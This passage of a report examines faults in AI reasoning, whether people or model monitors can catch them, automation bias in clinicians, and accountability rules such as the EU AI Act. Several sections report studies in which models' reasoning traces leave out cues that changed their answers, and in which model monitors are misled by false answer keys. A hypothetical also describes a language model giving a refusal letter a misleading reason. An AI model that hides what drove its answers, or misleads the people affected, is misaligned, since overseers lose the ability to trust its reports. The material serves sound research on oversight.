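The first method learns a confidence threshold from familiar cases and counts how many new cases exceed it. The second counts how often models give the same answer, and the third compares the mix of labels a model predicts with the true mix in familiar data. All three work very well on corrupted photographs, the kind of shift earlier studies used most. On the X-rays, the third method tends to rank the worst classifiers highest.

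Shortcuts explain much of this. In a collection of portraits, most of the blond people were women, and classifiers learned to call blond men "not blond" with high confidence. Other classifiers trained on the same portraits can learn the same rule, so they may all agree and all be wrong. The methods worked much better when the researchers tested a different collection one category at a time, in groups without strong shortcuts.

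Knowing about a fault could be most valuable here. Someone who knows that a classifier relies on ink marks can foresee trouble at a clinic that doesn't use them, however confident the classifier is. *ODP-Bench* couldn't compare the two approaches because its classifiers write no reasoning. In the language model results above, confidence lost much of its value when the currency sign changed, but it was equally weak in every programming language.

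### Automatic step-checkers can fail on unfamiliar text

Measuring fault rates at scale requires software that grades reasoning, and this software faces distribution shift too. A common tool is the process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used such models to guide seven language models. The reward models improved the results of ordinary mathematical models but did not help models trained to reason at length, and sometimes made their results worse. The long-reasoning models write in a different style, with remarks about their own thinking that rarely appear in standard solutions.

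The researchers then examined what one process reward model had learned. Of the internal features they analysed, 80% responded to formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, rather than to mathematics. This shows how a change of style could alter a score even when the reasoning is no worse. The 80% is a share of the features, not of their influence on the score, which can differ from one feature to another.

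General-purpose models used as checkers can also score very differently from one collection to another. Wang and colleagues report a balanced score that combines the share of faulty steps found with the share of sound steps cleared. A panel of three copies of one open model scored 82 out of 100 on difficult competition mathematics and 62 on a collection that also covers science, coding and general reasoning. The two collections may differ in difficulty and in how people labelled them, so the drop can't be attributed to unfamiliar text alone. Still, a hospital that saw its fault rate double after switching models would need people to regrade a sample of traces from before and after the switch to tell whether the reasoning or the grading had changed.

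### Incidents in use

Aviation and medicine collect reports of near misses on the theory that mistakes that were caught have the same causes as mistakes that did harm. A similar case could be made for logging faults in AI reasoning, but none of the studies above followed a system in use to see whether faults came before incidents. Their results don't show whether faults predict harm, because several other things have to happen before a fault injures someone.

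Suppose a hospital's logs show 100 reasoning faults in a month, and 40 of them lead to wrong answers. If staff catch 35 of the wrong answers and one in five of the rest harms a patient, the result is one incident. Another hospital might have 200 faults and 80 wrong answers but fewer incidents, because staff there catch all but one. A study would therefore have to record both how the system reasons and how well people check its answers.

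AI logs have an advantage over voluntary reports because a random sample of traces doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. A hospital with many reported near misses may have more hazards or just more conscientious staff. The rarity of incidents is a harder problem, because small yearly counts vary a lot by chance. A hospital that averages five incidents a year would record between two and eight in about nine years out of ten. To detect a relation between fault rates and incidents, researchers would need many hospitals or a more common outcome, such as how often staff have to correct the system.

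## Can people or other models find the faults by reading the reasoning?

A person or another model reading an AI system's reasoning trace can catch a fault only if the trace shows it and the reader notices it. If the system that gives every child 300 mg of a drug states that rule in its trace, a pharmacist can object. But if it recalls the figure and then writes "15 × 20 = 300" for a 20 kg child, the pharmacist sees only a correct calculation. If 60% of faults show in traces and reviewers notice 80% of those, reviewers will catch 48% of all faults, and even perfect reviewers would catch only 60%.

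### Testing whether a trace shows what produced the answer

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting an influence that they can then look for in the trace.

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue that favours another option, such as a note saying that an expert chose B.
3. If the answer moves to B, they check whether the trace mentions the cue. A trace that gives only other reasons has left out what changed the answer.

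Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 (Young 2026, *Lie to Me*). In a later test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions, and the rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. These figures are less precise than the decimals imply, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

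Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who found that on 445 logic puzzles DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, a trace is least likely to reveal a shortcut when the shortcut happens to lead to the right answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace that omits a cue may be incomplete without misrepresenting the rest of the reasoning. To test this, researchers sampled many traces for each question. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one small model's faithfulness score rose to nearly 0.9 if a mention in any of 16 traces counted, while two others stayed below 0.5. For cues hidden in metadata or visual marks, extra traces barely helped. The possibility that traces are merely incomplete is a good reason not to read a 25% faithfulness score as meaning that 75% of traces are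 fabricated. It helps reviewers less, because they normally see one trace per case and can't object to an influence that it leaves out.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Without hints, the models were right 86% to 92% of the time. When the prompt included a hint naming a wrong option as correct, they chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint 51% of the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. A doctor reading the explanations would therefore often have had no sign that a hint had influenced the answer. Most real prompts contain much weaker cues than a flat statement of the answer, so these rates don't show how often a hidden influence decides an ordinary medical answer.

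Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out one reasoning step at a time and asked the models again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Some steps may have had no influence, but an answer can also stay the same because the remaining steps support it well enough. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) treats the experiment as the closest yet to a clinical test of faithfulness, but notes that it was small and used only multiple-choice questions.

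Another approach is to change the case and check whether the reasoning trace reflects the change. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited medical questions by reversing the severity of a condition, negating a finding or changing the patient's age or sex. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", but Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across the models whose reasoning was available, the trace did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same after 72.9% of such edits.

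Two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed, so the unchanged answers are not the problem. Some of the edits may also have made no difference, in which case the trace did not need to address them. But accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers corrupted the written reasoning, which suggests that many of the traces contributed little. Most of the models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, so the rate may be lower in leading systems.

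A reader can't easily tell from the text which reasoning steps affected the answer. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), when a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, the two reasoning traces were still 96% as similar as pairs that reached the same answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), adding a cue sharply reduced the number of steps that affected the answer, even when the model would have chosen the same answer without it.

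### What the reviewer gets to see

The reasoning that a model produces before answering is often more informative than the explanation it gives the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a cue had influenced the answer, and used a keyword search to look for mentions of the cue in both texts. Both mentioned it in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. In 55.4%, only the preliminary reasoning mentioned it, so someone who read only the final explanation would have missed it. A keyword search can't show whether the model also acknowledged being influenced by the cue.

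Customers can't always read the preliminary reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May 2026 OpenAI supplied only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some of Anthropic's models returned none by default. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. When they do, there may be nothing to review.

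### Model reviewers and the answer key

Even a complete trace helps only if the reviewer notices the fault. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight language models as reviewers, or monitors, using the physics solutions from their study. These included 24 right answers with an error in the reasoning. They first asked the monitors to find errors without telling them the right answers. The monitors differed widely, as the results for four of them show.

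| Monitor | Flawed solutions it flagged | Sound solutions it passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged almost every solution as faulty, including nearly all the flawed ones. Claude Fable 5 was much more useful, but it missed about a quarter of the flawed solutions.

The researchers then gave the monitors the right answer, told them to trust it, and warned them that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Among solutions with wrong answers, the share of errors the monitors detected rose by 29.9 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, it fell by 8.3 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0. So there was no evidence that the change helped in the cases where a reviewer can't find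 the fault by checking the answer.

Overall scores can mislead because a method can score well while missing every flawed solution that reaches a right answer. Suppose a rule ignores the reasoning and flags any solution whose final answer differs from the key. It catches 83 of the 107 flawed solutions, misses the 24 with right answers, and raises no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions caught and the share of sound ones passed, is 89%. The eight monitors averaged 80% with the key and 64% without it.

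Most of those 24 faults were harmless, so missing them matters less than it may seem. Without the key, the monitors flagged the two solutions with failed arguments 88% of the time, compared with about half the time for the others. That is mildly encouraging, but two solutions are far too few to establish a pattern.

These comparisons involve different solutions, so the researchers also ran an experiment that changed only the answer key. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the monitors that each wrong answer was correct. Detection was 0.659 lower than with the true key and 0.389 lower than with no key. In 177 cases, a monitor with no key had found the exact step where the error began. It passed the solution in 98 of those cases (55%) when given the false key, but in only 2 when given the true key.

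The reverse test paired 50 sound solutions with a wrong answer key. The share flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor reported an error in a middle step of the reasoning, although the steps were sound and unchanged. A detailed diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that a monitor has checked the argument.

Because the solutions were identical in each comparison, the experiment shows that the supplied answer strongly affects the verdict on the reasoning. It doesn't prove that monitors ignore the reasoning, or that they are wrong to rely on a trustworthy answer key. But keys can be wrong, as some of this benchmark's were, and a false key misled stronger monitors too. Claude Fable 5's detection rate fell from 83% without a key to 19% with the false one. A hospital reviewing live cases has no trusted key, so the monitors' results without one are a better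 guide to how they would perform there.

### Good solvers can be lenient graders

Withholding the answer key doesn't remove the bias towards right answers, because a capable reviewer can often work out the answer itself. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, tested Gemini 3 Flash on model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. The model detected 93.5% of the faulty solutions with wrong final answers and 83% of those with right ones.

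Their main data came from students. One student worked out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and making the result negative "since there are negatives". This gives −3, which is correct, but the same rule fails on (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. Gemini detected 84% of such hidden misconceptions and wrongly flagged 6% of the sound answers. Hidden misconceptions are rare, so most of its warnings were false. If 16 in 1,000 right answers hide a misconception, a reviewer with those rates finds 13 of them and raises 59 false alarms. Over 70% of these misconceptions came from two questions where a common mistake happened to give the right number, which a teacher could fix by choosing different numbers.

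The bias can be much larger. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged the reasoning in correct solutions to mathematics problems but kept the answers. They removed an essential step, shuffled the steps, deleted a premise from the question or substituted a circular argument. Each of the nine models tested could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. As graders, the models marked down between 25.2% (o1) and 83.4% (Claude Fable 5) of the damaged solutions, with GPT-5 at 51.6%.

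In one problem, a collector has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The damaged solution justified its answer of 20 trucks with a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation that wasn't in the solution.

The researchers also recruited 195 people, who solved 80.8% of their problems and marked down 74.5% of the damaged solutions, so they were only slightly worse at grading than at solving. They worked only on primary-school problems, while the models also had harder ones, so the scores don't show that people are better graders than most models. People did little better than chance when a step was missing, which some readers may see as brevity rather than a fault.

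To test whether the right answer was causing the leniency, Sun and colleagues took damaged solutions that four open models had passed and added 1 to the final answer. The models then rejected between 50% and 87% of them. This shows that the models had passed many of these solutions because of the answer, though rejecting a solution with a wrong answer isn't poor judgement in itself. The researchers got similar results when they left the text unchanged and altered only the model's internal representation of the answer.

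Some tasks, such as planning an experiment, have no final answer to check. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) showed models two versions of a plan for a machine learning experiment, one with a planted flaw, and asked which was sounder. Models saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if they chose correctly both times, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Scores rose rapidly, from 43% for Opus 4.6 to 77.9% for Opus 5. The researchers estimate that only 86% of the pairs are valid, so some of the misses may not be mistakes. Still, a model's reviews need checking if its verdict changes with the order of the plans.

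Stronger models' reasoning may also be harder to review. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested how often weaker models could finish a problem when given partial reasoning traces from 12 open models. Traces from more accurate models tended to be slightly less useful (a correlation of −0.39). Human experts were better than the best models of the time at finding flaws on some of the tasks in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of annotated errors in fields such as medicine and mathematics.

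### Professionals who receive wrong advice

People tend to accept automated advice even when they have evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

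Training in AI doesn't remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14.0 points lower than the others for diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment, and their rate of choosing the right leading diagnosis was 18.3 points lower. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, reasoning scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

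*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made diagnoses less accurate than those made without AI.

### When explanations help

An explanation gives a professional something to check, but it can also make wrong advice more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

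*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that varied whether the AI's recommendations were right. Clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reports that the AI's correctness and clinicians' existing attitudes toward AI had more consistent effects than explanations did.

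Citations to medical sources can help physicians or mislead them, as Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer exam questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. Their response to the AI depended heavily on whether they thought at least one source supported its answer.

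| Situation | No source seemed to support the AI | A source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to the right answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

Physicians were good at rejecting wrong advice when the sources plainly didn't support it, so checking the sources was useful. The danger came when the sources seemed relevant. However, the researchers did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive sources. Physicians already persuaded by the AI's answer may have been more inclined to see support in its sources, so the table doesn't prove that the citations caused the bad decisions.

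A second opinion may work better than a longer explanation from the same system. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial in which 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three models from other families. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial doesn't show how much the accuracy figure and the signal each contributed, and the signal would help less with a mistake that all the models make.

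### What a signature on each decision can catch

Some laws require human oversight of AI, and one common form is to have a person sign off on each decision. Counts from Chanda and colleagues allow an estimate of how many AI errors this catches. The AI was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. The physicians had been right in 48 of those when working alone, but in only 31 after seeing the AI's answer, so their review stopped about a third of the AI's errors. Across all the decisions, the AI alone was right in 87.5%, and the physicians with its help were right in 82.6%. *AI Consilium* likewise cites two randomized trials in which doctors working with an AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

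These studies leave out one of the main advantages of involving a person. An exam question contains all the facts the test-taker will get, but a nurse can see the patient. In the earlier example of a child weighed in pounds, every step of the calculation is sound, so a model that reads only the trace cannot detect the error. A nurse who sees a baby and a dose for a 20 kg child can stop the error without reading any reasoning. A signature is most valuable when the signer has such information or knows enough to reach a different answer independently.

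A person who signs off on a model's decisions is much less likely to catch a faulty method when the answer is right, because neither the outcome nor the patient gives them a reason to look further. If the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, even a careful reading may not help. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases and still followed bad advice, and someone who signs dozens of decisions a day has far less time for each.

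Some faults are hard to see in any single decision. The European Commission (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair. A refused loan can look reasonable on its own, and discrimination may show only when someone compares how the system treats many similar applicants.

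## If a system is accurate enough, does its reasoning matter?

Since reviewers often miss faults in a system's reasoning, an organization might ignore the reasoning and judge the system by its results. This can be sensible if the organization wants the reasoning only as evidence of how accurate the system will be in future, because good test results can sometimes replace that evidence. But the organization may also owe the person affected an explanation of its decision, which an accuracy score cannot provide.

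### The case for judging by results

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies people's moods. Plausible theories have sometimes been a worse guide than experience. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

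In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should treat AI the same way and accept an opaque system if careful tests show it works. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) see the same idea behind the many recent calls for randomized trials of medical AI.

Insisting on a readable system could also lead to deaths. Suppose an opaque model finds 950 of 1,000 cancers and the best readable one finds 920. A hospital that chooses the readable model misses 30 more cancers.

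In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues add that the usual explanations of opaque models are poor. Developers often produce them by training a second, simpler model to imitate the first one's outputs. The imitation may give reasons that had nothing to do with the original prediction, and changing a few pixels of an image can produce a quite different explanation. A doctor who reads it gains what they call "ersatz understanding". They would prefer regulators to require clinical trials of how a device performs when its intended users operate it, at least for riskier devices. But they also report that most AI devices on the US market were cleared by showing equivalence to an existing device, usually without a trial. The comparison with tested drugs doesn't fit devices cleared without a trial, though regulators could require one.

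### The case for models that people can inspect

Rudin (2018) had already made a similar criticism of these explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, but drew the opposite conclusion. If an imitation matches the original model on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are. Rudin recommends instead using a model simple enough for people to read directly.

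The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. It takes more than 130 inputs. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and
- anyone with more than three.

A judge can see at once that these rules ignore how serious the current charge is. They also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

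Readable models can even end up more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from seeing what the models had learned and correcting the data. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well, or at least making sellers report how accurate a readable one would be.

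The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Babic and colleagues accept that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of a few meaningful facts about each person. They expect readable models to be less accurate mainly on images and genetic sequences. Rudin's ban would not cover today's language models, because no readable model can do what they do.

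Another reply is that the more accurate model may not save more lives. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* points out that clinicians may prefer a readable model to a more accurate opaque one. Critics had called the preference for readable systems a "lethal prejudice", and the paper makes the same charge against the preference for accurate black boxes. If doctors act on 90% of the readable model's findings in the example above but only 80% of the opaque one's, they will treat 828 cancers with the first and 760 with the second. Those percentages are invented, and the experiments on automation bias show that doctors can also follow wrong advice too readily. Only a test with real users can show which model helps more patients.

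### Why a drug's results carry over

As Ratti and Zuchowski explain, a successful drug trial shows only that a molecule works at a certain dose and schedule, for certain patients, as measured by certain outcomes. A doctor then has to judge whether a new patient is similar enough to those in the trial. The same applies to an AI system that has done well on one population of cases. Anyone who relies on the drug analogy therefore needs a reason to expect the results to carry over, and medicine has more such reasons than AI does.

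| Reason to expect a drug to work elsewhere | Nearest equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|
| The molecule stays the same | A fixed version, if the supplier keeps it available |
| Trials in several places agree | External validation at several sites, repeated for new versions |
| Doctors report side effects after approval | Monitoring of errors, where users eventually learn the right answer |
| Researchers know something about how the body handles the drug | Knowledge of which features the system relies on |

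In the last row, reasoning matters even to someone who cares only about results. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that rightly rates doubtful tumours as more serious when the patient lives near a toxic factory. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the model may start to cause unnecessary operations. These are hard to spot because removing a harmless tumour looks like a successful operation. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomized trials would reveal the problem. But a hospital that knew the model used patients' addresses would have a reason to start checking when the factory closed.

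Knowing what a prediction is based on can also give people reason to doubt an accuracy score from the start. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a 2020 study in which Poore and colleagues reported that a model could detect cancer from microbial DNA with 95% to 100% accuracy. Many of the microbes had never appeared in studies of human disease, and some were known only from extreme environments. Gihawi and colleagues later showed that supposedly microbial sequences were human DNA that had contaminated the reference databases. A microbiologist could have seen that something was wrong from the list of species, but not from the accuracy figure.

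Ratti and Zuchowski propose that developers document the conditions in which they built a system, how they measured its performance and what they intended it for, so that users can judge whether its results will carry over. A hospital could then compare those conditions with its own. This would help only with differences that someone thought to record, so it would not have helped with the different scanners at Mount Sinai, which the researchers discovered afterwards.

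### A model that changes every few months

According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research*, a 2026 workshop paper, researchers can measure an AI system's effects without knowing how it works, as they do with drugs, but drugs have a stable composition, while AI systems change with updates and depend on their surroundings. If a trial takes two years and the supplier releases a new version every four months, the tested version will be six releases old when the results appear. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that randomized trials are still lacking for diagnostic systems that keep learning while in use.

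Even a well-run trial supports only a limited claim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) notes that a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis tests the model together with the doctors who use it and their routines. If the doctors caught the model's mistakes, a good result doesn't show that the model would be safe without them, or that a busier hospital would get the same benefit.

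A hospital could keep using the version from the trial. The comparison with a drug would then still hold, but the hospital would give up later improvements, and its patient population would still change. If it updates instead, someone has to test each new version, because an update can do better on ordinary tasks and worse on others, as GPT-5.6 did.

Short tests on local cases are the closest practical substitute for a new trial. They can show whether a version gives more right answers on those cases, but not whether patients do better. Evidence about reasoning would be especially useful between tests, when a version is too new to have a track record. But little direct evidence so far shows that faults in a model's reasoning predict its later errors, so reasoning traces with no apparent faults can't replace the missing results.

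### What a decision-maker owes the person affected

Some philosophers argue that people need reasons for the decisions made about them, however accurate the system is. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* gives the example of a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. The city used the results in deciding whom to fire, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the results to them. Vredenburgh argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which includes planning around an institution's rules and getting its mistakes corrected. This interest is strongest where people can't avoid the institution, and it applies equally whether the opaque decisions come from an office or an algorithm.

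A system can fail this standard even if all its predictions are correct. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an employer whose model correctly predicts how long people stay in a job. The employer rejects an applicant with a low forecast, concluding that the applicant lacks diligence. But people also leave because of poor working conditions or better offers, so the model doesn't measure diligence. Greater accuracy wouldn't make the employer's conclusion fair.

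Critics doubt that a right to an explanation is the best protection. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to get from automated systems and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that such a right would usually be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or less effective than other protections. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think this happens too rarely to support a general right.

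The critics have a strong case against a duty to explain everything inside a model, but a weaker one against a duty to let people challenge decisions. Huang and Grote (2026) separate the two issues in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Experts can show that a model is reliable enough to use on a whole population, and the public can reasonably rely on their work. But a person who wants to overturn one decision needs information about that decision, which the model's good track record doesn't provide.

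### One refused loan

Suppose a bank gains $1 whenever a borrower repays and loses $4 whenever one defaults. It breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%, so it approves an application if

p̂(x̃) > 0.80

where x̃ is the information the bank holds about the applicant and p̂ is the model's estimate of the chance that she will repay. She gets an estimate of 74%, and the bank refuses her.

If the estimate is well calibrated, 74 of every 100 such applicants would have repaid. Lending to all 100 would still lose the bank $30 (26 × 4 − 74), so refusing them is sensible given what the bank knows. Anyone who judges the bank by its overall results has no reason to object, but the applicant may be one of the 74 who would have repaid.

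US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The bank might tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned $5,000 more. That could help her plan, but it doesn't show whether the refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) find in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanation methods can at best reveal an error somewhere among similar cases. They identify three kinds of evidence, listed in the first three rows of the table, that should change the bank's mind by its own standards. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay.

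| What the applicant discovers | What accuracy alone requires | What the bank owes her if she has a claim to reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's file lists a debt she has already repaid | Better record-keeping, if such mistakes are common | A corrected file and a new decision |
| Other models, equally well supported, would approve her | Nothing, if switching models wouldn't raise accuracy | A review, because the choice between the models was arbitrary |
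| The model ignores her signed contract for a better-paid job | Nothing, unless using such facts improves accuracy overall | A decision that takes the contract into account |
| Defaults have risen since the bank tested the model | A new test before the bank relies on it again | The same test, since a clear reason based on a bad estimate is no help to her |

Most people who favor judging systems by results would still correct a false record. The middle column shows only what would follow if nothing but accuracy mattered.

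Suppose a language model writes the applicant's refusal letter and gives her income as the reason, when the bank's model had mainly used her postcode. However persuasive the letter is, it isn't evidence that the estimate is accurate. It also misleads her, because she might spend a year raising her income and then be refused again because of her postcode.

When a hospital uses a model to decide whether to refer a patient to a specialist, the right standard for the model depends on why the patient might be refused. If the model finds no disease on a scan, the patient mostly needs it to be right, and a readable but less accurate model could do harm. If there are too few appointments and the model decides who gets one, the hospital is rationing care. Babic and colleagues make an exception for this kind of case, and would use a readable model to allocate scarce dialysis machines even if it were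 less accurate, so that everyone could know the rules in advance.

Writers on both sides also suggest letting people change a model's inputs to see how its output changes. Babic and colleagues would let users request outputs for altered cases, and Huang and Grote would give people a limited number of such queries about decisions that affect them. The refused applicant could then enter her new salary and see whether the answer changed. But she would still need to see her file to discover that it listed a debt she had already repaid.

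## What do regulators require beyond an accuracy score?

American law already gives refused loan applicants a right to specific reasons, and the EU has passed a law that will give such applicants a right to an explanation. American and European regulators also want developers to test systems on the kinds of cases they will handle in use, and want someone to monitor the systems after release. None of the rules and guidance described below requires anyone to test whether a system's right answers came from sound reasoning.

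Much of this material is not yet binding, or never will be. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US medical devices | US bank models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy measure | Developer chooses and declares it | Developer proposes it for a stated use | Bank compares outputs with real outcomes |
| Match between test data and use | Data must suit the intended people and setting | Test data should represent the intended patients | Tests may use new cases and later periods |
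| Robustness | Required, including against attacks | Mainly through results for different groups and conditions | No separate heading |
| Basis of individual decisions | Explanation on request, for some uses | No general duty, but software whose basis a clinician can check may be exempt | Specific reasons for refusing credit, under a separate law |
| Monitoring after release | Developer and user both have duties | Makers must report serious harm; wider monitoring varies | Recommended |
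| Legal force | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Device law binds, guidance does not | Guidance does not bind, credit law does |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 bans a short list of practices and sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess credit, screen job applicants or sort emergency patients, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

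Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but names no figure. The developer chooses the measures and declares the results in the instructions for use. A supplier in Epic's position could truthfully have declared a misleading AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, because the main fault lay in how Epic had defined sepsis. Article 10, on data, is more useful here because it requires developers to state what they assume their data measure. A reviewer who read that billing codes stood for sepsis could have questioned that assumption.

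Article 10 also requires the data, including test data, to be sufficiently representative of the people the system is for and to take account of the geographical, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used. A developer who built an appendicitis model in Regensburg for sale in Düsseldorf would have to consider how the patients and ultrasound records differ between the two cities.

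Article 15's robustness rules require systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers must also guard against deliberate attacks, including inputs designed to cause a mistake. A new scanner or a change in the mix of patients could count as an inconsistency in the surroundings, but the article doesn't include the term "distribution shift" or set a test that systems must pass.

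Two further articles concern the organization that uses the system. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the accuracy users can expect, the foreseeable circumstances that could change it and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. It also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, although trained doctors in the trials described earlier still followed wrong advice.

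Under Article 86, if an organization relies on a high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, a person who believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or rights can demand an explanation. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not how the model computed its output. For example, a bank could say that it refused a loan because of a low repayment estimate and list the main facts behind it. The right covers uses such as credit, employment and emergency triage, but not AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a product, such as software that reads scans.

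EU data protection law already requires some explanation of automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that showing how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

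### Later dates and missing standards

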